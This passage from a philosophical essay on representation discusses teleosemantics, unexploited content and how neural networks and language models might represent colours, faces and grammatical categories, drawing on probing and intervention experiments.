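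He would do better to distinguish representations that people use by thinking from those built into the system whose behaviour they regulate. Maps and words affect what people do through their thoughts, so it is reasonable to look for a thought when we ask how a reader has interpreted a map. A thermostat's strip, a plant's clock and a driver's memory are built in, and O'Brien's account of mental vehicles in terms of dispositions suits all three, whether or not the system has a mind. The dance doesn't fit neatly into either group, since it is outside the follower's body, like a map, but she can use it without thinking. A single definition that covers all these cases would have to replace the thought with something weaker, as Millikan does.

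### A dance that no bee follows

Suppose a bee dances where no other bee notices her. Nothing uses this dance, but on Millikan's theory it has the same content as a dance with twenty followers, because bees that followed earlier dances established the rule *r*. Biologists treat functions in general this way. Millikan gives the example of sperm, most of which never reach an egg, although their function is still to fertilise one.

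In effect, Millikan requires that someone has read vehicles of the same kind, but not that anyone has read the individual copy. No one has read the map in the drawer, but people have read other maps by the same rules, and mapmakers kept making maps because readers found them useful. So the map represents the three towns, and the misprint misrepresents them. The undeciphered tablet and the guidebook that outlives its readers also keep their content, whereas the chance pebbles never had any. These are the answers most people would give, and Millikan can give the same answers for the driver's firing rates, although nobody made those by following rules for reading them.

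The rule also covers dances that have never occurred. Even if no bee has ever run for 3.1 seconds at 137 degrees, *r* pairs that dance with a place. This explains why the dot for the remote farm on the county map represents that farm even if no one has ever looked at the dot.

But a theory that relies on history has odd results for a creature without one. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble an exact physical duplicate of him. Suppose the lightning duplicates the driver instead. The duplicate gets into a car in Aldham, her cells reach 30 firings a second by the church, and she turns off for a pie. Neither natural selection nor learning has shaped her cells, so according to the theory they represent nothing. They can't misrepresent anything either, so if they fire sluggishly and she drives 2 kilometres past the turning, no state of her brain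 is mistaken about where she is.

Many people find this hard to believe. Teleosemanticists can answer that they are investigating what representation is in actual animals, as chemists investigated what water is, and that our intuitions about impossible coincidences are poor evidence in both cases. If learning counts as the relevant kind of history, the duplicate would also start to acquire one as soon as some of her habits worked better than others. But the theory would still imply that for the first few minutes only the driver's brain represents the road, even though the duplicate's brain is doing everything the driver's does.

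### Content that nobody has learned to use

A theory based on past use also has difficulty with uses that haven't happened yet. In *Representation and Unexploited Content*, Cummins, Blackmon, Byrd and colleagues (2006) argue that a representation can have content that the system containing it can't currently exploit. They think any theory of content must allow for this if it is to support cognitive science, and that teleosemantics can't.

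We can reconstruct the argument with the driver's firing rates. Suppose that at first her brain uses the rates only as cues, so that she looks for one turning when the rate is 30 and another when it is 40. A year later she has also learned to judge the distance between Brook and Carse, through a mechanism that subtracts one rate from the other.

1. After she has learned this, the difference between the rates represents the 4 kilometres between the towns.
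2. She could learn it only because the difference already matched the distance.
3. Learning changed what her brain does with the rates, but not the rates themselves.
4. So the difference already represented the distance before she learned to use it.
5. But at that time the difference had never affected what she did, so neither selection nor learning could have given it the function of representing the distance.
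6. So a vehicle can have content that it doesn't owe to such a function.

A teleosemanticist can deal with this example fairly easily. If a rate of 30 represents the 8-kilometre point and a rate of 40 represents the 12-kilometre point, then the points are 4 kilometres apart. The new content was implicit in what the rates already represented.

This reply doesn't work if the unused match concerns something that doesn't follow from what the rates already represented. Suppose the cells also fire less regularly on steep stretches of road, and nothing in the driver's brain responds to this until she learns to use it to decide when to change gear. Teleosemanticists then have to say that the irregularity at first merely varied with the steepness and only later began to represent it. Cummins and his co-authors would presumably object that this leaves her learning unexplained, because she needed something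 to learn from.

A triadic theorist can answer by rejecting the step from 2 to 4. For the driver to learn, the irregularity had to match the steepness, and this match is the ground of a representation, but it doesn't follow that the representation already existed. Similarly, the rings in a tree matched its age long before anyone counted them, which is why counting them works. The first person to count them discovered this match and began to use it, and we can explain her success without adding that the rings already represented the tree's age. In the terms used for unread maps, the irregularity was a potential representation of steepness and became an actual one when the driver's brain began to use it.

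The two sides disagree about more than the word "content", because they also have to explain error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cummins's distinction between a representation's content and its *target*, the thing it is aimed at representing. If you see a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and take it for a cat, your brain state has a cat as its content and the newspaper as its target, and the mistake is the mismatch between them. Representation here is a three-place relation between vehicle, target and content. Unlike Peirce's three-place relation, it doesn't include an interpretation.

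The distinction works well for the misprinted map, whose dots give a layout with gaps of 10 and 2 kilometres that doesn't match its target, the actual road. But a representing vehicle has a target only if something applies it to one. Suppose a noisy lorry makes the driver's cells fire irregularly on a flat stretch of road. After she has learned to use the irregularity, she changes down for a hill that isn't there, which is plainly an error. Before she learned, nothing in her brain applied the irregularity to the road's steepness, so there was no more reason to call it a false report of this road than a true report of a hillier one.

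So even if unexploited content exists, it apparently can't be mistaken until something uses it. Cummins and his co-authors might accept this, because their distinction allows content without a target. Ramsey thinks we would conclude that a notion that left no room for misrepresentation wasn't a notion of representation at all. By his standard, the unused match seems to lack something essential. And since matches are so common, those who call the steepness its content must explain why other things with the same pattern aren't its content too.

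They suspect that other philosophers have missed unexploited content by failing to distinguish representation from indication and by tending to think of representation as reference. A map can have a layout that nobody has applied to a place, but it makes little sense to say that a name refers if nobody has ever used it for anything. O'Brien shares their distrust of reference, but concludes that pictures and maps need an interpreter.

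### When the scientist assigns the content

Millikan and Cummins both assume that there is a fact about what a vehicle represents, regardless of who is asking. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Mental Representation, Naturalism, and Teleosemantics*, says that teleosemantics aims to show how inner states could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". Frances Egan gives up this aim for the inner states that computational theories of the mind describe. She thinks that the vehicles are real and cause behaviour, but that scientists assign contents to them partly to make explanation easier.

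Her simplest example is an adding machine. When two physical states p₁ and p₂ together cause a third, p₃, the machine adds if there is a mapping *f* from its states to numbers such that

f(p₃) = f(p₁) + f(p₂).

For instance, the states that *f* maps to 8 and 4 cause the state that it maps to 12. In living things, the computation also has a function in an environment. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) uses a theory of reaching by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, in which the brain computes the hand's position, subtracts it from the target's position, and converts the difference into changes in joint angles. If the hand is at (20, 10) and a cup is at (50, 30), measured in centimetres, the difference is (30, 20). A mariner who knows his own position and a treasure's, both measured from his home port, can work out his course by the same subtraction.

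Egan calls the numbers and operations *mathematical content*, and she includes them in the theory itself. She calls what a number stands for, such as the position of a hand, *cognitive content*, and describes it as an "intentional gloss" on the theory. The gloss connects the subtraction with what we wanted to explain, how people pick up cups, and helps scientists keep track of what is going on. But she holds that the theory doesn't need the gloss to explain why people succeed and sometimes fail. It can explain this by describing the computation and how the inner states normally vary with things outside.

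This makes the frog's case much less troublesome. A biologist explaining how frogs survive in a pond will say that the frog's state represents a fly, while one studying how its eyes work may say that it represents a small dark moving thing. Both may be right, but they can't assign any content they like. Egan says that we could interpret a system's states as representing share prices only if they tracked the market, which would require a causal connection with it. But tracking relations leave several contents open, and which one applies depends on the purpose of the explanation.

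The scientist is then a kind of interpreter, but not von Eckardt's kind. For von Eckardt, the vehicle produces the interpretation in the subject who uses it. The driver's belief about Brook affects her own other beliefs and actions. The biologist's gloss on the frog's state is part of an explanation she gives to other people, and it has no effect on the frog. If all the biologists died, von Eckardt could still say that the frog's state has an interpretation, provided that she counts the state's effects on the frog as cognitive. On Egan's view, the state would go on tracking flies and moving the tongue, but nothing would settle whether its content was a fly or a small dark moving thing.

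Morgan regards a similar consequence as a serious objection to Ramsey, who says in one passage that what a theory sets out to explain determines what an inner model represents. It would follow that rats' inner maps had no determinate content until scientists began to study rats. Egan can accept such a consequence more easily than Ramsey can, because she doesn't need the content to explain how rats get home. Their maps varied with their surroundings and guided them well enough before there were any scientists.

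However, Egan can't apply the same treatment to everyone's thoughts. A biologist who assigns a content to a frog's state must herself have thoughts about flies. If those thoughts had content only because another scientist had assigned it, the regress would return. Egan directs her account at theories of how people and animals represent things, and such theories assume that people and animals do represent things. That restriction is legitimate, but it means her account can't by itself explain how the biologist's thoughts come to be about flies.

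Egan must also account for error. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argue that agents must be able to misrepresent if they are to learn from their mistakes, and that we need misrepresentation to explain certain failures of action. They conclude that contents are as real as vehicles. Suppose someone reaches for a cup, closes her hand 3 centimetres short of it, and reaches further next time. It seems natural to say that she corrected a false estimate of the cup's position, and that the estimate was false before any psychologist described it.

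Egan could describe how the brain corrects a reach without using the word "misrepresentation". On Shadmehr and Wise's theory, the brain keeps comparing the position of the hand with that of the target and moves the hand until the difference is zero. This compares one inner state with another, so we can describe it using only subtraction. But if the inner state for the target is off by 3 centimetres, the difference could be zero while the hand is still 3 centimetres from the cup. To explain the miss, we have to compare this state with the actual position of the cup. Egan can say that the state no longer varies with the cup's position as it normally does, and leave "misrepresentation" to the gloss. Bielecka and Miłkowski would call the same failure misrepresentation. Both descriptions rely on a standard for how the state *ought* to vary with the cup's position. Egan takes hers from normal conditions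 and from the task the theorist wants to explain, while Millikan would look for it in the history of whatever uses the state.

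## Who or what could interpret the states inside a neural network?

An artificial neural network consists of simple *units* in a series of *layers*. Each unit has a number, its *activation*, and each connection from one unit to another has a *weight*, which measures how strongly the first affects the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the units to nerve cells and the weights to the synapses that link them. The activations of the input layer come from outside, for example from the pixels of a photograph. Every later unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and applies a fixed function *f* to the total:

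h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The layers between the input and the output are called *hidden layers*. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. After training, the weights usually stay the same, while the activations change with every input.

In *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (*Cognitive Processing*, 2005), O'Brien and Opie discuss a network that Laakso and Cottrell designed in 2000 to name colours. Each of its 61 input units receives the amount of light a coloured card reflects at one wavelength in the range 400 to 700 nanometres. The input units connect to 3 hidden units, which connect to 5 output units for red, green, blue, yellow and purple. After training on 523 sets of these measurements, the network named the colour correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Each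 card produces a pattern of activation across the three hidden units, which researchers would routinely call a representation of the card's colour.

### Is a hidden pattern like a map or like a memory?

Most people would say that a colour-naming network has no mind, so its hidden patterns seem to be non-mental vehicles, like maps. O'Brien and Opie's definition then requires a subject who thinks about the card because of the pattern. But the pattern is also part of the system whose output it controls, which makes it more like the driver's memory of the road. If we treat it like the memory, it only has to change what the system is disposed to do about the card, and no one has to think about the card.

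We can choose the second treatment without assuming the network has a mind, since O'Brien's argument about mental vehicles relied on the example of a thermostat. The two treatments are also compatible, because a state of the driver's brain guides her steering, and a neuroscientist with a scanner might read that same state much as other people read maps. So we have to ask about each possible interpreter separately.

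A paint shop might use the network to sort sample cards. A sensor measures each card, and a screen shows the name of a colour. A shop assistant reads "purple" and thinks that the card is purple. The word on the screen is an ordinary non-mental vehicle, and both von Eckardt and O'Brien would accept the assistant as its interpreter. It is an actual representation once she has read it, though O'Brien would add that it represents only while she is thinking about the card. If the word disappears before anyone reads it, it is only ever a potential representation.

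The hidden pattern is a harder case. It helped to cause the word, so it triggered her thought about the card, and a different pattern would have given her a different thought. Taken literally, O'Brien's definition therefore implies that the pattern represents the card to her, but it implies the same of the electrical signals in the cable behind the screen. When a friend telephones, you interpret her words and not the current in the wire, although your thoughts depend on both. The assistant can't read hidden patterns, and she would learn nothing from the three numbers if we showed them to her. If a vehicle represents something for people only when they have an established way of reading such things, the hidden pattern doesn't represent the card to her.

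A researcher may be able to interpret these states. O'Brien and Opie trained a series of networks on the same data and plotted each hidden pattern as a point in a cube, with one axis for each hidden unit. Planes could separate the points for each colour from the rest. Someone who knows this can see a new point among the purple ones and think that the card is purple, without checking the output. She counts as an interpreter under both O'Brien's definition and von Eckardt's, so the pattern is an actual representation to her. The patterns that nobody plots are at most potential representations, and each lasts only until the next card replaces it. Unlike the map in the drawer, most of them will never be read, although feeding in the same numbers again will produce another pattern just like the first.

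However, the researcher's reading does not affect what the network does with the card. She is in much the same position as Egan's biologist, who assigns a content to the frog's state without affecting how the frog catches flies.

The output layer uses the pattern whether or not a researcher is watching. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes an example of Azhar's with two hidden units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and an output unit whose answer depends on whether

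2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3

is positive or negative. Hidden activations of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1.9, and activations of −0.5 and −0.2 give −1.3, so the unit puts these inputs in different classes. All the patterns on one side of a straight line get the same answer. Azhar assigns content to the whole region on each side. He takes a region's content to be the class of input with which it shares the most information, which is roughly the class it best indicates. Nicholas Shea assigns content to clusters of patterns instead. On both views, two purple cards can produce slightly different patterns with exactly the same content, which makes sense if all that matters is which answer the output layer gives.

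Millikan could call the output layer a consumer if training counts as the right kind of selection. Training preserved the weights that turned the patterns from purple cards into the answer "purple", somewhat as natural selection preserved the bees' way of responding to dances. If the output layer is a consumer, the pattern is an actual representation whenever the layer processes it. O'Brien's definition for maps and words excludes the output layer, because the layer has no thoughts. Von Eckardt would have to decide whether turning three numbers into five is a cognitive effect, and whether it relates the layer to the card. The second condition is harder to meet, because the layer produces only more activations. If those are about the card only because another layer interprets them, the regress starts again.

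It stops if the system does something to the card. Suppose the shop adds a mechanical arm that drops each card into one of five boxes. A hidden pattern now disposes the machine to put this card in the purple box. O'Brien's account of mental vehicles can count this as an interpretation, as long as the machine is a subject and the pattern has this effect because of how it resembles the colours. The pattern would be an actual representation as soon as it changed the machine's dispositions, even if the arm jammed before dropping the card.

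The sensor and the arm also help determine what the patterns are about. The same network could sort tide readings with identical arithmetic, if they came in batches of 61 and their curves had the right shapes. The machine is connected with cards because it measures and moves them, just as the driver's steering connects her firing rates with places rather than shelves. If a network only reads numbers from one file and writes numbers to another, its connection with anything else has to come from the people who made the first file or will use the second.

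### The file on the disk

When the shop's computer is off, the colour network remains as a file of 198 weights (61 × 3 from the input to the hidden layer and 3 × 5 from there to the output) and 8 constants. The file contains no hidden patterns. A hidden pattern doesn't exist until a card comes in, so it can't be even a potential representation while the computer is off.

The weights do exist overnight, so they could be potential representations if they are vehicles at all. A researcher could print them out and study them, or a program could load them and start sorting. If the network has already sorted a thousand cards, we might say that its weights are actual representations because they have been used. But a computer copies the weights from its disk into working memory and calculates with the copy. So if each individual vehicle needs its own interpretation, the file on the disk may still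 be only a potential representation, even after years of sorting. This makes no difference on Millikan's theory, because she asks about the history of vehicles of that kind.

O'Brien's account of dispositions also treats the disk and the working memory differently. A machine that has loaded the weights is disposed to put purple cards in the purple box, even if no card arrives for an hour. The loaded weights are rather like the driver's memory of the road while she is asleep, which is still connected to whatever will guide her driving tomorrow. The file on the disk is more like the map in her glove compartment, because something has to fetch it first. But the contrast isn't sharp. If the computer starts by itself at nine and loads the file, then even at midnight the whole machine is disposed to sort any cards that arrive after nine.

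### Do the weights represent anything?

O'Brien and Opie argue that they do, starting from their definition of computation. Every physical system, even a cup of tea, follows laws, so one can find some mathematical function that it carries out. They think computation has to be something more special if it is to help explain intelligence, so they define it as a causal process that involves representing vehicles and whose course is shaped by the content of those vehicles.

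On the usual account, a network computes by turning input patterns into hidden patterns and hidden patterns into outputs. O'Brien and Opie agree that the hidden patterns are representations, because the distances between them match similarities and differences among the things the network has learned to sort. But they regard the account as inadequate. When a card's spectrum comes in, the weights between the input and hidden layers determine which hidden pattern appears. Because the pattern is a product of this step, its content can't explain how the step went. They fear that if nothing else in the network has content that explains it, the network merely associates one idea with another, as its critics say.

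This complaint applies only to the first step. The hidden pattern helps to determine the output, and O'Brien and Opie concede in a footnote that relations among hidden patterns affect later processing. A defender of the usual account could add that the input pattern also has content and affects the hidden pattern. But this would still not explain the colour network's main achievement, which is turning 61 measurements into three numbers that separate purple cards from blue ones.

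Many researchers would say that the weights hold the network's long-term knowledge. William Ramsey objected in 1997 that this explains nothing. We can often point to the rule that controls a particular step in a conventional program, but a trained network's know-how is spread over all its weights, and no single weight contains a command. Comparing whole sets of weights doesn't reveal an obvious pattern either. O'Brien and Opie trained 20 networks to name the five colours with nearly perfect accuracy and compared the hidden-layer weights of all 190 pairs. The correlations were scattered around zero. This may be partly because hidden units have no fixed order, so the first unit in one network may play the same role as the third in another.

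They then looked at each hidden unit separately. They call the weights leading into a hidden unit its *fan-in*, so each fan-in in the colour network has 61 weights, one for each wavelength. For this test they used three hidden units and an easier task, with about 25 cards each of red, green and blue. In the network they show, each fan-in had roughly the same shape on a graph as the average spectrum of one colour. The first unit's fan-in resembled the blue spectrum, the second's the red and the third's the green.

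This is a structural resemblance, since the relative sizes of the weights match the relative amounts of light. It also does some work. A hidden unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, a calculation that mathematicians call the *dot product*. O'Brien and Opie describe it as a measure of how similar the input is to the fan-in, so that each fan-in acts as a filter for one shape of spectrum. Take just three wavelengths, short, medium and long, and suppose that a red card reflects (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and a blue one (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the fan-in has exactly the shape of the red spectrum, the totals are

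red card: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.54

blue card: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The red card activates the unit more, as it should. But a nearly white card that reflects (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) gives 0.9, more than the red card itself. The dot product measures similarity of shape only if we hold brightness constant. Weights of (−1, 0, 1) would work better, since the three cards would then give 0.6, −0.6 and 0. These weights still rise from short to long wavelengths, as the red spectrum does, so O'Brien and Opie could say that the resemblance survives. But the resemblance is looser than their description of a filter suggests, and the change in weights that loosens it also stops the white card from activating the unit more than the red card does.

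Townsend tested whether the result generalises, using all five colours. In two networks with five hidden units, some fan-ins looked like the average spectrum of a colour and others didn't. In networks with two, three, four or 25 hidden units, he found no clear match, and some fan-ins had erratic shapes. O'Brien and Opie's example had one hidden unit for each colour, which may be why the match was so neat. A network with three hidden units can't have a separate filter for each of five colours. Townsend suggests that the shapes may be spread over several fan-ins in complicated combinations. That may be true, but a complicated enough combination can match almost anything, so someone would have to say in advance which combinations count.

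### Comparing distances between patterns

The hidden patterns have proved easier to compare than the weights. Two networks may have different numbers of hidden units, so we can't compare their activations one by one. Laakso and Cottrell instead compared the distances between patterns within each network. For example, suppose the patterns for a red, a yellow and a green card in one network are 1, 2 and 3 units apart, taking the three pairs in a fixed order. If the distances in another network are 2, 4 and 6, the two lists have a correlation of 1, because the patterns have the same arrangement on a different scale. Unrelated lists have a correlation near 0.

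Townsend applied this method to hundreds of networks that he trained himself, and added two comparisons. In the first, he averaged all the patterns for each category, such as red, and compared the distances between the averages. In the second, he compared the distances between patterns within a single category. The colour networks in the table learned to name five hues and had between 2 and 25 hidden units. The face networks learned to identify people from one of two sets of photographs. The first set had 8 pictures of each of 10 people, and the second had 11 pictures of each of 15 people.

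| Average correlation between networks | All patterns | Category averages | Within a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour networks | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Face networks, 80 hidden units, first set | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Face networks, 80 hidden units, second set | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Face networks, 5 to 25 hidden units, first set | 0.83 | 0.07 | below 0.1 |
| Face networks, 5 to 25 hidden units, second set | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

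The small face networks have a high figure in the first column and a figure near zero in the second. Each network places pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people further apart. This is enough to make the full lists of distances correlate, even if one network places Ann next to Beth and another places them at opposite ends. The small networks all group the pictures by person, but they differ in which people they place near each other.

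When Townsend gave networks the same colour cards but trained them to judge lightness or saturation instead of hue, the patterns for different tasks had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.57. So the arrangement depends on the task and doesn't simply copy the input. He also compared the averages with the Munsell system, a standard way of ordering colours by how people judge them, which arranges hues in a circle and lightness and saturation along separate lines. The correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.97.

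These figures are impressive, but the test with five hues is not very demanding. Five evenly spaced points on a circle have only two distances between them, one for neighbours and a longer one for non-neighbours, so the comparison tests little more than whether the network puts neighbouring hues closer together than the others. The circle with ten hues is a harder test, and the correlation there was 0.97. Some of the structure was probably already in the light, since the distances between the average input patterns for each hue had a correlation of about 0.8 with the distances between the hidden averages.

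This may also help to explain why small networks had a stable arrangement for colours but not for faces. Townsend suggests that the small face networks lacked the capacity to encode relations that their task didn't require, but says that the difference needs more research. Colour networks of the same size did encode such relations. Perhaps neighbouring hues reflect light so similarly that training almost inevitably places them close together, whereas ten people's faces have no such simple order. The large face networks mostly had similar arrangements, but Townsend looked at which people one of them placed closest together and found it unclear whether human judges would have chosen the same ones.

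### Does the structure show that anything interprets it?

Townsend thinks his results support structural accounts of representation, and they do show that many networks have the resemblance O'Brien and Opie need. But O'Brien also requires the pattern to affect what the system does about the object, and to do so *because* of the resemblance.

The small face networks suggest that this second condition can fail. All of Townsend's face networks recognised between 91 and 99 per cent of the pictures he had kept back for testing. The small ones did this without any shared arrangement of people, so a network can evidently tell Ann from Beth without placing Ann at the right distance from everyone else. The arrangement in the large networks may therefore play no part in recognition. The circle of hues may likewise play no part in naming colours, because the output layer has to put each pattern on the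 right side of some boundaries, and it answers "red" whether the region for yellow is next to the region for red or furthest from it.

Townsend accepts this, and says such relations carry information that the network doesn't explicitly use. He calls them an example of the unexploited content that Cummins and his co-authors described. On a triadic account, they are the ground of a possible representation and become part of an actual one only when something relies on them. A researcher who reads the circle off the graph would be enough to meet O'Brien's definition of non-mental representation. So would a second network that took the hidden patterns and used the distances between them to choose colours that go well together, if we accept consumers that don't think.

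The output layer does use the division into regions. If we swapped the purple and green patterns and left everything else alone, the machine would drop purple cards in the green box. So this division has the strongest case for having an interpreter inside the network, but it is also the least map-like structure, because it separates purple from green without indicating how far apart they are.

### The case for doing without representations

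In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) argue that we should stop describing neural networks in terms of representations. Researchers took the word "representation", they say, from an older theory of the mind, on which thinking is the manipulation of symbols that stand for things in the world. Someone who builds a machine to manipulate symbols decides what each symbol means, but nobody decides what a hidden activation means. To call the activation a symbol, they argue, we have to suppose that the network assigns meanings itself, as if it were its own designer. They see no technical reason to suppose this, since nobody can break down what a trained network does into a series of operations on symbols.

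An engineer might reply that these representations are useful. She can take the activations from a late layer of a network that has learned one task with photographs, called an *embedding*, feed them to a second program, and get good results on another task. Beckmann and colleagues answer that an embedding corresponds to one particular photograph rather than a general property, that nobody can recover the photograph perfectly from it, and that it is the engineer who chooses to use it. Embeddings are therefore representations for the scientist, and their usefulness doesn't show what the network relies on.

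The first two points are weak objections to these accounts. The shop assistant's thought that a card is purple is also about one particular card, and nobody could perfectly reconstruct the road from the driver's map. The third point is better, and it agrees with what O'Brien's definition implies about the researcher and her graph, but it leaves out the second program. The engineer chooses the embedding, much as a shopkeeper chooses a thermostat, but the program then uses it without her, and the program works only because the embedding preserves something about the photograph.

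Beckmann and colleagues suggest that we think of a trained network as having something like habits rather than symbols. They draw on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind man with a cane. A beginner might work out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand, and then the kerb's shape from the cane's position. Once he is used to the cane, he feels the kerb at its tip without working anything out. His past experience has changed how he perceives, without leaving separate records to consult. Similarly, each training example shifts a network's weights slightly instead of being stored, and all the weights take part in processing every new input.

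This description of the weights is attractive and suits Peirce's theory well, because he allowed the chain of interpretation to end in a habit. On a Peircean reading, the weights would be closer to the driver's ability to read maps than to a map. They would be the habit by which the system interprets an input, and we wouldn't have to find something that interprets *them*. O'Brien and Opie treat the weights as further vehicles, so they do have to say what uses them. Their example of the filter doesn't obviously favour their description, since someone with a habit of looking for red things also responds more strongly to whatever resembles red.

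But the argument against symbols doesn't extend to everything that people call a representation. O'Brien and Opie also reject symbols as a model for networks. They compare networks to analogue computers, whose states physically resemble what they represent, so no designer has to assign meanings one at a time. Beckmann and colleagues could say that, again, only the scientist notices this resemblance. They would have a good case for the circle of hues in Townsend's networks, but a weaker one for the regions that the output layer uses to sort the cards.

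In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Poldrack (2020) goes much further in the other direction, arguing that any system that behaves intelligently *must* contain representations. A black-and-white picture of his cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible shades, which allows far more possible pictures than there are atoms in the universe. No system could learn the right response to each picture separately, so a successful one must use the structure of the world, such as the fact that neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

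This is a good argument that a network has to suit the world. But a shark's body suits the way water flows, and few people would say it represents water. Beckmann and colleagues could accept everything Poldrack says about the number of pictures and reply that good habits generalise too. To show that the network also represents the world, we need some state that stands for something and can misrepresent it.

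In Poldrack's example, researchers alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people don't notice, and a network then classifies it as a gibbon. He argues that this is plainly a mistake, and that we needn't wonder whether the network's "gibbon" state really means "gibbon or doctored panda". We know that the training was meant to reduce errors in classifying objects. People chose that objective and labelled the pictures, so they help to set the standard for what counts as a mistake. But a follower of Millikan could say that training then gave the network's own states their function.

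Either way, the objective measures only the final answer, so it can show that "gibbon" is the wrong output for this picture but not which earlier state was at fault. We could equally say that a hidden pattern falsely represented a gibbon and the later layers passed the error on, or that the pattern correctly represented an odd-looking panda and the later layers misread it. The tired driver's firing rates raised the same difficulty, and knowing that she missed her turning didn't resolve it.

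## How can experiments tell whether a network uses what its states encode?

Suppose the paint shop sorts only two kinds of card. Each red card reflects 0.7 units of red light and 0.1 units of blue, and each blue card does the reverse. A tiny network receives these two amounts, *r* and *b*, and has two hidden units:

h₁ = r − b

h₂ = 2r + b.

The network computes 1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂ and answers "red" if the result is positive and "blue" if it is negative. A weight of 0 is the same as no connection, so only h₁ affects the answer.

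| | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red card | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Red |
| Blue card | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.6 | Blue |

A *probe* is a separate model that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The rule "red if h₂ is above 1.2, otherwise blue" is a very simple probe, and it is right about every card. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the internal activity, made to see how it affects later processing and output. Setting h₂ to 0 for every card changes none of the answers, but setting h₁ to 0 instead makes the output 0 for both kinds of card.

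We should expect an unused unit like h₂ to encode colour. Because h₂ doesn't affect the output, training leaves the weights leading into it at their random starting values. Here those values are 2 and 1, but any two different numbers would have given red and blue cards different activations.

A dyadic theorist who requires only a reliable correlation must say that h₂ represents colour, just as h₁ does. One who also requires the right kind of origin can disagree, because training shaped the weights into h₁ but not those into h₂. If a potential interpreter is enough, the answer depends on whose abilities count. The researcher can read colour from h₂ with the probe, so h₂ is at least a potential representation for the researcher. The output unit could also use h₂ if somebody gave h₂ a nonzero weight, but the network would then need a new rule, just as the driver would need one to take the pepper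 pot to stand for Brook.

If representation requires an actual interpreter, h₂ doesn't represent colour to the network, though h₁ may. But h₂ does represent colour to the researcher once she has run the probe and read the result. A successful probe therefore gives a state an interpreter without showing whether it already had one.

### Information, usability and use

Researchers disagree about cases like h₂ partly because they use the word "representation" differently. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and distinguish four aspects of representation. An internal state may carry *information* about something, meaning that the two vary together. This information may be *useful* for the system's goals. It may be in a *usable format*, so that later stages could extract it. And the system may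 *actually use* the state, so that the state affects what happens next.

A state can have some of these features without the others. A rat looking for food in a maze may have cells that carry easily readable information about the texture of the walls, which doesn't help it find the food. The retina carries very useful information about which object an animal is looking at, but the brain has to process the signals much further before this information is in a usable format. Researchers often test for a usable format with a *linear* probe, which can only multiply each activation by a number, add up the results and compare the totals.

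Baker and colleagues sort research into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. For example, your heart rate represents how excited you are. At Level 2, the information must be useful or in a usable format. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. They don't regard the higher levels as better, because different projects need different concepts. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Nobody marked a higher level for publishing than for thinking, but some marked a lower one. This informal poll suggests that some researchers who care about use have evidence only of usability.

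Level 1 roughly corresponds to a plain dyadic account, Level 2 to the requirement of a potential interpreter, and Level 3 to the requirement of an actual one. The first two matches are imperfect. At Level 1, causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes, which few dyadic theorists would accept. At Level 2, we have to decide whose use counts. An encrypted file is usable only by someone with the key, and Baker and colleagues point out that one part of a brain can't use information in another part that can't affect it. By that stricter standard, the network couldn't use h₂, even though its format is very simple.

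The third match fails in a more important way, because a state can affect what a system does without anything interpreting it as being about an object. Unplugging the paint shop's computer also changes its output, but the electric current doesn't represent colour. Baker and colleagues compare two ways of interfering with a frog's response to prey. A stroke might disrupt the response, as might stimulating exactly the right cells to make the frog hallucinate a worm. Only the hallucination makes the frog do what would be appropriate if a worm were there.

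Von Eckardt's constraint relies on the same distinction to exclude the driver's annoyance at the rustling map. If an experimenter changes a state and the output changes in some way, she has shown only that the state has an effect, as the map does when its rustling annoys the driver. To show that the network uses what the state encodes, as a driver does when reading the map, she has to show that the new output fits what the changed state is supposed to represent.

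Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as whatever process or entity the representation feeds into, provided that it performs the task in question. The user therefore need not be a little person inside the head. It may be the whole animal, a part of its brain or a scientist outside it. On this definition, the output unit uses h₁ and the researcher uses h₂. But the content may change with the user. A security system could treat the electrical activity of a person's brain as her password, whatever that activity represents to her. A triadic theorist can accept this, since she already says that a vehicle represents its object *to* someone.

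### Criteria for language models

A *language model* is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we need to know what it means for a state inside BERT to represent a word as a verb.

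Harding proposes three criteria. The model's states must carry information about the property, the model must use this information for its task, and it must be possible for a state to misrepresent the property. She defines the first with a standard measure from information theory. If Z is the property and h the internal state, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

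where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before we look at the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average error, measured in the same units, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains. So if half the cards are red, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the state carries at least 0.8 bits of information about colour. A probe that fails shows much less, because another might succeed.

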